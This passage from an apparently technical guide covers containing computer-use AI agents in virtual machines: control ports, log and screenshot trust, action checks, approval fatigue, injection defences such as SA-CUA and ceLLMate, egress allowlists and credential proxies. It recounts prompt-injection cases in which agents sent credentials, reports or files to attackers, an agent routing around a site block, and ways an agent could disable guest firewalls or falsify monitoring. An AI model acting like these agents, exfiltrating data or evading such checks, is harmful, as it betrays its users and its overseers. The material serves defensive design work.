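| 5000 | Control server in OSWorld and Scale | Run commands, read files and see the screen |
| 9222 | Chrome's control port in OSWorld | Operate the browser, including its signed-in accounts |
| 5900, 5910 and 8006 | Remote viewing in OSWorld or Scale | Watch the desktop and often operate it |
| 8080 | VLC media player in OSWorld | Control the player |

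OSWorld's guide tells users to open the firewall ports the benchmark needs. It sets Chrome's control port to listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network address the machine has, and gives VLC's web interface the password "password", though the interface documentation advises users to change default passwords in production and configure firewalls appropriately. On a rented cloud server with a public address, the open ports could expose the whole guest to strangers.

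A server can listen on 127.0.0.1 instead of 0.0.0.0, so that only programs on the same machine can reach it. Clawperator, a small project for controlling Android devices, does this by default. A control server in a guest usually can't, because the host's requests arrive from outside the guest. The operator can instead make the forwarded port available only at the host's own 127.0.0.1, so that other computers on the network can't connect to it.

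Other programs on the host can still reach the server, so it is worth requiring a password or token as well. Open WebUI's *Open Terminal*, a server that runs commands for AI models, requires a bearer token for everything except a health check and temporary file-transfer links. A bearer token is a secret string sent with each request, and the server accepts anyone who has it. Scale's published example of a command request includes no credential. Scale may restrict access in other ways, but a developer who copies the example into a home-made server should add authentication.

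A token protects the control server from outsiders but does little against the agent, because an agent with administrator rights can usually read whatever the server uses to check the token. Each guest should therefore have a different token, so that an agent that finds the one in its own guest can't use it to access the others. Plain HTTP sends the token unencrypted, so traffic that leaves the host should go through HTTPS or an SSH connection.

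### How far to trust screenshots and logs

Everything the agent and the operator know about the guest passes through the control layer, and much of it comes from software the agent can change. In OSWorld, the control server inside the guest takes the screenshots, so hostile software that takes over the guest can return a false one, such as a desktop that still shows a deleted folder. It can also falsify the accessibility tree, command output and the guest's logs.

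Capturing the screen from outside the guest removes one of these weaknesses, because the guest's software can't replace the picture with a different file. In MatToolBench, the outer container captures the screen. *OSWorld Integration*, a developer's guide, describes capturing it on the host from the display that QEMU provides. But the guest still controls what its screen shows, so a program in the guest can display "Saved" when it has saved nothing.

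The host program's record of its own requests is much more trustworthy. The program can record exactly which clicks and commands it sent, and an agent confined to the guest can't edit a log on the host. Anthropic recommends logging every action with its parameters and result. OSWorld saves the actions, screenshots and a video in a results folder where the user starts the run. Open Terminal also logs all command output, but to a file on the server, so the log is less trustworthy if the server runs in the guest.

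Still, a log of requests doesn't fully describe what happened. An entry such as `left_click (727, 454)` means little without the screenshot that preceded it. If the agent starts a script in the guest, the host records one command, even if the script changes a thousand files.

An operator who wants to investigate an accident later needs to store the original screenshots separately, because the model's history may not keep them. Each screenshot takes up about 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so 318 of them would need about 318,000 to 572,000. To save space, Anthropic suggests that programs using its older models keep only the last few screenshots and delete the earlier ones in groups. The stored copies and the action log both need protection, because the screenshots show every email and bank page the agent opened and the log may include passwords it typed.

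Comparing several kinds of evidence makes it harder for a mistake or a falsified record to go unnoticed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, a benchmark in which an automated judge examines files, screenshots, logs and the agent's actions together. This works well against honest errors, such as an agent claiming to have saved a file when it hasn't. It helps less if someone has taken over the guest, because the files and screenshots may all be false in the same way.

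The operator should check important actions against a record that the guest can't edit. If an agent reports that it has submitted an employee's expense claim, the employee can open the claims site on another computer and check that the claim appears exactly once.

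## Checking actions before they run

The employee can look at the claims site afterwards to see whether the agent submitted the right claim, but by then a wrong one has already gone in. The host program handles every action before it reaches the guest, so a developer can also add a check there that can refuse the action. The check has to work out what the action would do, which is the hard part.

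### Why a click is hard to judge

The host program can't tell what a click will do from the action name and coordinates alone. For example, an agent might be reading an electricity bill on the supplier's website when the model requests `left_click` at (640, 400). The click scrolls the page if the bill viewer's scroll bar is at that point, but if a "Pay now" button is there, it makes a payment that restoring a snapshot won't reverse. The last screenshot helps show what is there, but a notice that loads a moment later can push the page down and leave "Pay now" where a harmless link used to be.

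*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts clicks with a tool such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`. A program can block emails to strangers by checking the `to` argument, but a click has no comparable argument to check.

Rules about clicks don't work well. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that allows clicks only at (246, 1023), which makes no sense because what is at that point depends on the website, its current state and the screen resolution. Blocking one kind of action doesn't help much either. When they stopped a browser agent from going directly to a certain site, it got there through a search engine.

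### Validity checks

The simplest checks, like the coordinate check described earlier, test whether a request makes sense. Anthropic's sample function applies the coordinate check only to left clicks. It accepts double clicks, drags and typed text without that check, and it also accepts a left click with no coordinates, which lands wherever the pointer already is. A developer who copies the function should at least extend the check to the other mouse actions, though the function would still allow a click on "Pay now" because the check doesn't cover what a click does.

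OpenAI has published much stricter examples. In one, the agent edits a note in a guest machine, and the driver (the program that performs the model's actions) refuses any input except the text of that note, Select All and Save. In another, the agent fills in a visitor badge form, and the sample permits only the form's controls and the name Mira.

Checks that allow only inputs the developer has permitted in advance would stop an agent from making a payment that isn't among them. They depend on the developer knowing every permitted input beforehand, which is realistic for an agent that fills in the same form all day, but few other jobs are so predictable.

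### Asking a person

The obvious check is to ask the user, who can look at the screen and knows what they wanted. According to the *Operator system card*, OpenAI's early computer-use agent Operator asked for confirmation before critical actions. OpenAI still advises developers to keep a human in the loop for high-impact actions. When actions come in batches, Anthropic recommends asking before each action rather than once for the whole batch.

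People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

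The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge (some reports had both problems). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. A program that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions nobody really agreed to.

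Better approval prompts help people judge an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

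| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

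In the invoice case, the summary told reviewers that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's further gain was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, which could be chance because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Reviewers also knew that judging requests was their whole job for about 20 minutes, so someone with other work to do would probably do worse.

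Asking the user to approve every action is also slow. At 16 seconds each, reviewing the 318 tool calls of an average *OSWorld 2.0* run would take about 85 minutes, and at 33 seconds each it would take nearly three hours. A person could do the median task in about 1.6 hours. Many of the tool calls only take screenshots and need no review, but the agent would still save its user very little time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one response to this fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The human testers caught only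 six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

This is a strong result for the classifier, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells it. It also concerns shell commands, which a classifier can read as text. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published figures cover only Claude Code and don't measure how well a classifier would judge a click at (640, 400). For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

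The operator can also request approval less often and for larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may just be requests for a different approach, but people are evidently reading the plans. One approval request before a payment that states the amount and recipient is probably more useful than fifty requests about individual clicks.

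### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

A classifier can look for prompt injection in what the agent is about to read, instead of judging the action. When Anthropic's classifiers flag something, they steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user, but they don't block its next action. Developers can contact support to have this turned off, for example in a product with no human in the loop.

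The classifier therefore works only if the model cooperates, and a model can detect an injection and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, tests detection and resistance separately.

Even a low false alarm rate adds up over many screenshots. *SnapGuard* (2026) evaluates a screenshot detector set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless samples, a rate chosen to limit disruption. An agent that takes 100 harmless screenshots in a job would trigger about five false alarms. That many would be too disruptive if each one stopped the job, but tolerable if each one only made the model double-check.

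Published results for Claude have improved quickly:

- For Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.
- For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical system, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.
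- For Claude Opus 5 in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios.

The Opus 4.6 figures show that an attacker who can send the agent two hundred emails is much more likely to succeed than an attacker who can send a single email.

Zero in 129 is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the tests left out. Seip and colleagues ran ten attacks they considered hard through Anthropic's computer-use tool, with its classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails from an address resembling a colleague's and sent a confidential sales report to the impostor. Neither email had to look like an attack,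 because asking a colleague for a report is normal.

### Keeping untrusted content away from the planner

Another approach is to design the agent so that planted text can't reach the model that chooses the actions. These designs use two models, here called the planner and the reader. The planner chooses every action but sees only trusted content. The reader sees the whole screen but can't act, and can answer only in a fixed format, such as a date or an email address.

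CaMeL-CUA, built by Foerster and colleagues, does this in the strictest way. The planner writes the entire plan as a program before it has any access to the screen. Because the plan has to cover whatever might appear, it averages 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, roughly half of which go unused in any one run. As the plan runs, the reader answers questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and the answers determine the next branch. Planted text can't add a step to the plan, but it can mislead the reader and push the agent into the wrong branch. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this.

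The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-CUA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on *OSWorld*, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28.4%. An agent doing real work usually gets one attempt, because retrying could repeat an action such as sending an email.

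*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the planner see webpages, but with placeholders over reviews, comments and other untrusted parts. In the main tests, the website's owner labels these parts. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The method works only in a browser, and when the planner needs free text from a masked part, the user has to approve it.

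SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, extends masking to the whole desktop. It starts with a black screen and reveals only the parts that its rules mark as trusted. The rules are based on the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen. For each application or type of webpage, a language model sees the tree with its text removed and proposes which parts only the application or the site's operator could have written. If a rule is missing, the planner sees too little, which may make the task fail but doesn't expose the planner to an attacker's text.

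The phishing case shows how the parts fit together. The user asks the agent to reply to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and attach the sales report. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Another model checks that the task is specific enough. It would send "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user, because a stranger could have written those instructions.
2. SA-CUA takes a screenshot and blacks out the emails. The planner can see the mail program's menus and toolbar.
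3. The planner asks the reader for the sender's address. SA-CUA stores the answer but doesn't show it to the planner.
4. The planner asks SA-CUA to verify the address. A component that hasn't seen it looks up Lisa Wong in the user's contact book, and an ordinary program compares the two.
5. If they match, the planner can see and use the address. If they don't, the address stays hidden and the planner can't send anything to it.

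In step 4, SA-CUA verifies values. An attacker can make the address comparison fail but can't use persuasion to make it pass, because no model judges whether the address looks right. SA-CUA can check other values against other sources, such as the user's request, the planner's own knowledge or a public registry for the name of a software package.

SA-CUA also allows clicks only on pixels that it has revealed, and both ends of a drag must meet this condition. It refuses typing when the selected text box is masked, but always allows scrolling. This partly solves the problem of the ambiguous click. SA-CUA still can't predict what a click will do, but it prevents the agent from clicking a button that a stranger put there.

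Seip and colleagues compared the systems on 185 tasks with planted attacks and 135 without. These are the completion rates with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

| Test set | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC: 65 tasks with harmful steps mixed into useful instructions | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| RTC-value: 78 tasks with a false address, link or other value | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
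| WASP: 42 tasks that don't require reading the attack | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| *OSWorld*: 36 ordinary tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM-B: 99 ordinary web tasks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 46.2% of the RTC tasks and 43.6% of the RTC-value tasks.

The 86.2% is very good, but the last two rows are a better guide to everyday work. In those rows, SA-CUA completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks require acting on information that nothing trusted can confirm, such as a seller's description of a laptop. On a separate set of hand-labelled screens, with rules written by the same model as in these tests, SA-CUA hid all 6,467 pieces of untrusted free text but also masked about 62% of the trusted items. On successful runs with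 GPT-5.6 Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching (reusing earlier computation).

Its protection assumes that the user is honest and has listed trusted websites and contacts beforehand, and that attackers can post content on trusted sites but can't break into them. Seip and colleagues also treat GitHub as a reliable reference for some values, although anyone can upload software there. In their set-up the accessibility tree comes from a server inside the guest, so malicious software that took over the guest could presumably falsify the mask too.

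SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still put private information in a public post. It also trusts whatever the planner types, so if the planner picks the wrong colleague from the contact book, the design won't stop the email.

### Judging the web requests that clicks produce

ceLLMate (Meng and colleagues, December 2025) checks actions later, after the agent has clicked but before the browser sends the resulting HTTP requests. These requests go from the guest to an outside service, and are much easier to interpret than the control layer's HTTP requests, which go from the host program to the guest and contain little more than "click here". On GitLab, for instance, a POST request to an address ending in `/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button the agent clicked.

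Meng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may spend up to $50 on Amazon:

1. The agent clicks the button that places the order, and the browser prepares a request to Amazon.
2. ceLLMate, which runs as a Chrome extension, holds the request and looks up its address in an "agent sitemap", a list that connects web requests to actions. It finds the action PlaceOrder.
3. The policy for PlaceOrder has a limit of $50. ceLLMate compares this with the total it has read from the checkout page.
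4. It lets the request through or blocks it.

An agent could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one. A language model reads the task and picks policies from a ready-made list, without seeing any webpages, and the user confirms the selection once. In tests on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three frontier models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in each category. They were less reliable at filling in details such as spending limits, with accuracy of 81% to 97% on the shopping tasks.

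To test the blocking in the worst case, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, for example by deleting a project or stealing access tokens. The policy allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows that the blocking works but not that the policies are good enough. A script that posted something harmful in an issue would have got through. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with ceLLMate on.

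ceLLMate adds little delay. A test with 11 page loads took 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. The bigger drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a sitemap for each website. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 project functions, and hope that website owners will publish their own. Where a sitemap has gaps, the user has only the protection they had before. ceLLMate also can't interpret WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

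The limits are more serious for a desktop agent. ceLLMate assumes that the agent stays within webpages and can't change the browser's settings, but an agent with administrator rights in a guest could remove the extension. Foerster and colleagues add that desktop applications have no single protocol where a similar check could run. Deleting a file in the guest produces no web request, and a desktop mail program usually sends messages over a different protocol. Missing the email matters much more in a VM, because a snapshot can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent message.

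### What each check costs and what it can stop

| Check | Effect on completed tasks | Delay or computing cost | Human attention | Irreversible actions it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate bounds | Probably none | Negligible | None | Almost none |
| Human confirmation | Reviewers refused 8 to 14% of legitimate requests | 16 to 39 seconds per decision | High | Any payment, message or disclosure that the person recognises as wrong |
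| Injection classifier | Depends on false alarms | Probably small | None | Those caused by planted text that it notices |
| SA-CUA | Roughly halved on ordinary tasks | 4.2 to 7.5 times the tokens | Trusted lists, and rewording of vague tasks | Payments and messages that planted text would cause |
| ceLLMate | Not measured | 7 to 15% on page loads | One confirmation per task | Web actions outside the policy, whatever the cause |

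A VM prevents none of the actions in the last column, since they take effect on outside services. The checks differ most in how they handle the agent's own mistakes, which caused the accidents described earlier. SA-CUA and injection classifiers are built to counter attacks, and would not stop an agent that misreads an amount and pays £840 instead of £84. ceLLMate would stop that payment if the user had set a limit of £100, and a person would stop it if they read the confirmation prompt.

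SA-CUA seems worth the overhead for an agent that reads email from strangers and can also send messages or spend money. An agent that works only on one company's internal site reads far less untrusted text, and a web policy like ceLLMate's would help more there, if someone has written the sitemap. For the expense claim, the employee could allow the agent to use only the claims site and set the host program to require approval once, just before the final click, while showing the total and the list of receipts.

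## Limiting network access, credentials and effects on outside services

A check on individual actions will sometimes let a bad one through. The operator can limit the damage in advance by restricting which outside services the guest can connect to and what the agent's accounts on those services can do.

### Why restoring the VM leaves outside effects in place

Suppose an agent works in a VM with internet access, using a browser that is signed in to the user's email. When it clicks Send, roughly this happens:

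1. The browser sends the message to the email provider, along with a session cookie (a piece of data that identifies a signed-in user).
2. The provider finds that the cookie is valid and treats the request as the user's own.
3. The provider saves a copy in the user's Sent folder and delivers the message to the recipient's provider.

Once an agent sends a message, copies may be on two companies' servers. Restoring a snapshot resets the guest but does not remove those copies, because the hypervisor has no control over the servers. Restoring the snapshot also cannot reverse a bill payment, unpublish a page or recover a file deleted from a cloud drive, because the bank, the website and the drive keep their own records.

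Some services have their own undo function, which is how Baude recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox. Whether it works depends on the provider and often on how soon someone notices the mistake.

Restoring the guest can add to the damage. If the agent pays an invoice at 10:00 and the operator then restores the 9:00 snapshot and restarts the job, the agent may pay it again, so the operator should check the bank's records first.

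### Address translation, guest firewalls and rules on the host

Many VMs reach the internet through network address translation (NAT). The guest has a private address, such as 192.168.122.15, that works only on the host's internal network. When the guest opens a connection, the host substitutes its own address, records the connection and passes the replies back. Connections started from outside normally can't reach the guest, because the host has no matching record.

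NAT hinders only incoming connections. The guest can still connect out to any address on the internet, so, as Nagashima points out, NAT is not an egress allowlist.

A firewall in the guest can block outgoing connections, but an agent with administrator rights can switch it off because its rules are settings in the guest's kernel. KVM-Agent's firewall has this weakness. Such a firewall protects well against accidental connections, such as to an office printer, but poorly against an agent that an attacker controls.

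Network rules are harder for the agent to remove when they are set on the host rather than in the guest. The agent can change any setting in the guest, but it has no account on the host, and all its traffic must leave through a virtual network card, which is software that the host controls. Docker Sandboxes, for example, sends all outgoing TCP traffic (the kind that carries most webpages and email) through a proxy on the host, according to Docker. The proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, refuses any destination that the user's policy doesn't allow.

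| Arrangement | Where it operates | What it restricts | Can an agent with administrator rights in the guest remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | Host | Unrequested incoming connections | No, but it doesn't limit outgoing connections |
| Guest firewall | Guest | Whatever its rules block | Yes |
| Host firewall or proxy | Host | Whatever its rules block | No, unless it escapes the VM or the operator leaves a gap |
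| Disconnected network | Host | All network traffic | No, with the same exceptions |

KVM-Agent leaves the internet open by default so that coding agents can download software. Users can add rules on the host, which Nagashima says must suit each network and the services the agent needs. Open access is a reasonable default for programming, because nobody can list every download in advance. But an agent that fills in forms on two websites needs access only to those two, and its operator has little reason to leave the rest open.

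Network rules for the VM cover only traffic from the VM. In a local session of Claude Cowork, the agent loop fetches webpages from outside the VM, so an administrator who restricted only the VM would not block these fetches. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, they follow the organisation's own egress settings.

### What an allowlist permits

An egress allowlist lets the guest connect only to named destinations. Anthropic recommends that developers use one to reduce exposure to malicious content, and it also limits where the agent can send data.

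Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security test in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The steps included a hidden request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

Training and classifiers did little here because they are designed to catch instructions that don't come from the user, and this user had willingly pasted in the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. An allowlist would have blocked the request even though neither the employee nor the model had detected a problem.

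An allowlist doesn't stop data from being stolen through a permitted destination. Anthropic reports that an outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could get Cowork to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on the allowlist, and the proxy let the upload through.

Anthropic's engineers now think of the allowlist as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain lets the agent do anything a visitor can do there. Allowing a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library may also let it publish the company's source code. Allowing the company's wiki lets the agent read pages and, if its account can edit, delete them.

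Allowed sites can also change after the operator approves them. Other people can post new text there, including planted instructions, and a company can alter how its online tool behaves. Anthropic notes that users can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at the same version, but can't do this with a remote one.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that checks both where a request is going and whose account it uses. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that particular VM. This addresses the problem more precisely than a longer list of domains could. The proxy runs inside the VM because it can identify the session's own requests only from there. An agent with administrator rights might therefore be able to interfere with it, as with any other program in the VM.

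In Anthropic's experience, the standard hypervisors and kernel restrictions held up, but the proxy its own engineers wrote failed. This is a good reason for a small team to use an existing proxy instead of writing one.

### A sealed network in RecreationWorld

Test designers can restrict the network much further because they decide what the task needs. *RecreationWorld* asks agents to rebuild an application by studying a running copy of it. It restricts network access to stop agents from downloading the original source code, and the same restrictions would also stop them from sending anything out.

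In the web tasks, the agent runs in a network with no routes to any other machine. The researchers then add two relays, small programs that each pass data between the agent and one fixed destination. One relay connects to the local web server that holds the site to be copied, and the other connects to the AI model. Before a run starts, a test program tries to reach public internet addresses. If a connection succeeds or a relay is missing, the software cancels the run. The finished site is built without either relay.

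The test before the run is worth copying because a failed connection attempt is much better evidence that network access is blocked than belief alone. A mistaken belief led to Claude's accidental break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

The other platforms have weaker seals:

- On Ubuntu, firewall rules apply to the agent's user account and let it reach only its own machine and the model. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee ends if the agent obtains higher privileges. This design therefore wouldn't suit KVM-Agent or OSWorld, where the agent has administrator rights from the start.
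- On Windows, the firewall blocks all outgoing connections except those to the model and, where necessary, to the servers that look up addresses. The software confirms that the block works before the agent starts.
- On Android, the researchers removed the real credentials and supplied the build files offline, but they don't claim to have verified a network filter.

Even the web version leaves one way for data to get out. If a company hosts the model, everything the agent reads and includes in its requests goes to that company. Running the model locally avoids this, but on a small computer it usually means using a weaker model.

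Cutting the virtual machine off from the network also rules out most office work, including nearly all of an accounts clerk's job. For the desktop tasks, the researchers rejected any application that needs a login or content from the network.

### Keeping account administration out of the guest

Once the guest can reach a service, the guest's credentials determine what it can do there. Nagashima separates using an account from administering it. The user keeps passwords, recovery codes and administrative browser sessions on the host or another trusted device, and the guest gets an access token for the service.

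An attacker who obtains a well-chosen token gets only the permissions attached to it, whereas one who obtains the account password could often change the recovery address, raise the spending limit and lock the owner out. Nagashima recommends that tokens be narrow, short-lived and revocable where the service allows this. GitHub, for instance, lets users create a token for selected projects, with chosen permissions and an expiry date. The project's owner can also require a person to review the agent's changes to the main version of the code.

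A token's expiry time limits how long a thief can use it. Suppose a stolen token allows spending of up to £500 a day. If it lasts 90 days and nobody notices the theft, the loss can reach about £45,000. If it lasts eight hours, the most the thief can spend is £500, or £1,000 if the daily limit resets during that time.

Services often also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. An access token's eight-hour limit gives little protection if a thief also has a refresh token that lasts for months. Operators should check which kinds of token the guest holds, because programs usually request them without prompting the user.

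A stolen token still works from any computer after the operator deletes the VM, because the service checks the token's signature or its own records, and the deletion changes neither. After a suspected break-in, the operator has to revoke the token through the service, from a device the agent couldn't reach. Revoking it prevents further use, but the thief keeps any data already downloaded.

To limit spending, Nagashima recommends either a subscription that can't run over or a cap that the provider enforces. A budget alert only notifies the owner, so an agent that starts spending at 2 a.m. can continue for six hours if the owner reads the alert at 8. The guest's credentials must not allow the agent to raise the cap. An AI provider's cap covers only the use of its models, so a company whose agent can access a payment card needs a separate limit at the bank.

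Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its local VM a token with reduced permissions for one session. The token can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's own login. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity on every service or act as an extension of its user. A separate account seems better wherever the service offers one, because the operator can close it without locking the user out, and the service's records show whether the user or the agent made a change.

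### Adding secrets outside the guest

Some systems never put the real credential in the guest at all. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes:

1. The user stores an API key in the host's keychain. The software ties the key to particular domains, and some add-ons need the user's approval before they can use it.
2. The agent's program in the sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the key.
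3. The program sends an encrypted web request to one of those domains.
4. The proxy on the host intercepts the request, writes the real key into its header (the part that carries login details) and forwards it.
5. The service replies as if the agent had held the key all along.

An attacker who takes over the sandbox and copies every file gets only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a similar system, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds credentials to matching requests. For access to LangChain's own service, the developer can either list the sandbox's permissions or let the sandbox inherit its creator's permissions. Inheriting them is quicker but may give the agent far more access than its job requires.

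Keeping a key in a proxy, where the agent can't see it, prevents the key from being stolen but not from being misused. If the key can delete a project, the agent can send the deletion request through the proxy, and the request will look normal. The key's permissions therefore matter as much as they would if the agent held the key itself.

Docker also documents several ways in which the protection is incomplete:

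- Some keys never leave the host but still work on request. By default, Docker turns on SSH-agent forwarding, which KVM-Agent disables. Software in the sandbox can't copy the user's login keys but can ask the host to sign with them, although some newer add-ons get this access only if they request it.
- An add-on can opt out of the placeholder for OAuth, a common way of signing in, and the real token then enters the sandbox.
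- A service may repeat a secret in its reply, for example in an error message. For custom secrets, the proxy tries to mask these, but Docker does not guarantee that it will catch every one.
- Stored keys for services are available to all sandboxes unless the user limits them to one. An agent working on one project could therefore use a key meant for another.

Host-side secrets suit agents that call services through an API (an interface for programs) better than agents that click through websites. Docker replaces custom placeholders only in request headers, but a website's login form normally sends the password in the request body. A placeholder typed into the form would reach the website unchanged, and the login would fail. After a successful login, the browser in the guest also holds a session cookie, which works much like a token. For a browser, the best substitute is probably a separate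 account with few permissions, which the operator signs out when the job ends.

### Local copies of services

An operator who only wants to test an agent can replace the outside services with copies, as *OSWorld 2.0* does. Seip and colleagues did the same when they tested SA-CUA, running their own copies of a forum, a file-sharing site, a chat service and GitLab. Language models simulated the other chat users, and all the credentials and private data were synthetic. The "malicious" websites were programs on the researchers' own machines, so a successful attack sent synthetic data to one of those programs.

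The researchers also reset every service between runs, which undoes the agent's changes to them. Restoring a VM snapshot can't do this for a live website. If an agent posts an insult on the forum or wrecks a GitLab project, the next run still starts from the original state. Because the researchers control the servers, they can also check the result directly in the services' data instead of relying on the agent's report.

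The copies are less realistic in several ways. A simulated colleague may answer more promptly and agreeably than a real one. The copied forum contains an existing public dataset with some invented additions, so nobody outside the test posts anything new. In *RecreationWorld*, the researchers wrote 44 of the 50 websites themselves and discarded candidates that depended on constantly changing content. Live sites also have fraud checks, outages and redesigns, any of which can lead an agent to take unfamiliar steps.

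An agent may also notice that it is being tested, which is a concern with Anthropic's sandbox results too. Seip and colleagues removed some obvious clues, such as web addresses pointing to the local machine, from part of their test set.

Simulated copies of outside services are very good for finding out what an agent does wrong. Their biggest drawback is that an agent using them can't complete real tasks, such as paying a supplier.

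### What government agencies recommend

The most relevant official guidance is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it and released it on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency. The British agency was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

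The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do the job with less risk. This advice is stricter than the way AI companies present their products. OpenAI's examples for GPT-6 Astra include updating customer records, which many companies would call sensitive.

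The agencies agree closely with Nagashima on credentials. They want each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions its task needs, and credentials that expire when the task is complete. They add that a system should check permissions at every request, because if it checks only at the start, an attacker who later takes over the agent can keep using an approval that no longer makes sense.

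The agencies recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, and give network egress and the deletion of critical records as examples. The operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Taken literally, the network example would require approval for every outbound connection, which would be unworkable for a browser because a single webpage can open dozens. Approving each new destination once would be more practical and would keep the list short enough for someone to read.

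For overall network design, the agencies point to the Zero Trust Architecture of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which a request gets no special trust for coming from inside the organisation's network. Anthropic recommends NIST's project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents to readers who need more than containment.

### An agent that processes invoices

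A hypothetical small company receives 30 invoices a month by email, totalling £24,000, and has £180,000 in the bank. The owner wants an agent to enter the invoices into the accounting software and pay them. The agent runs in a VM throughout.

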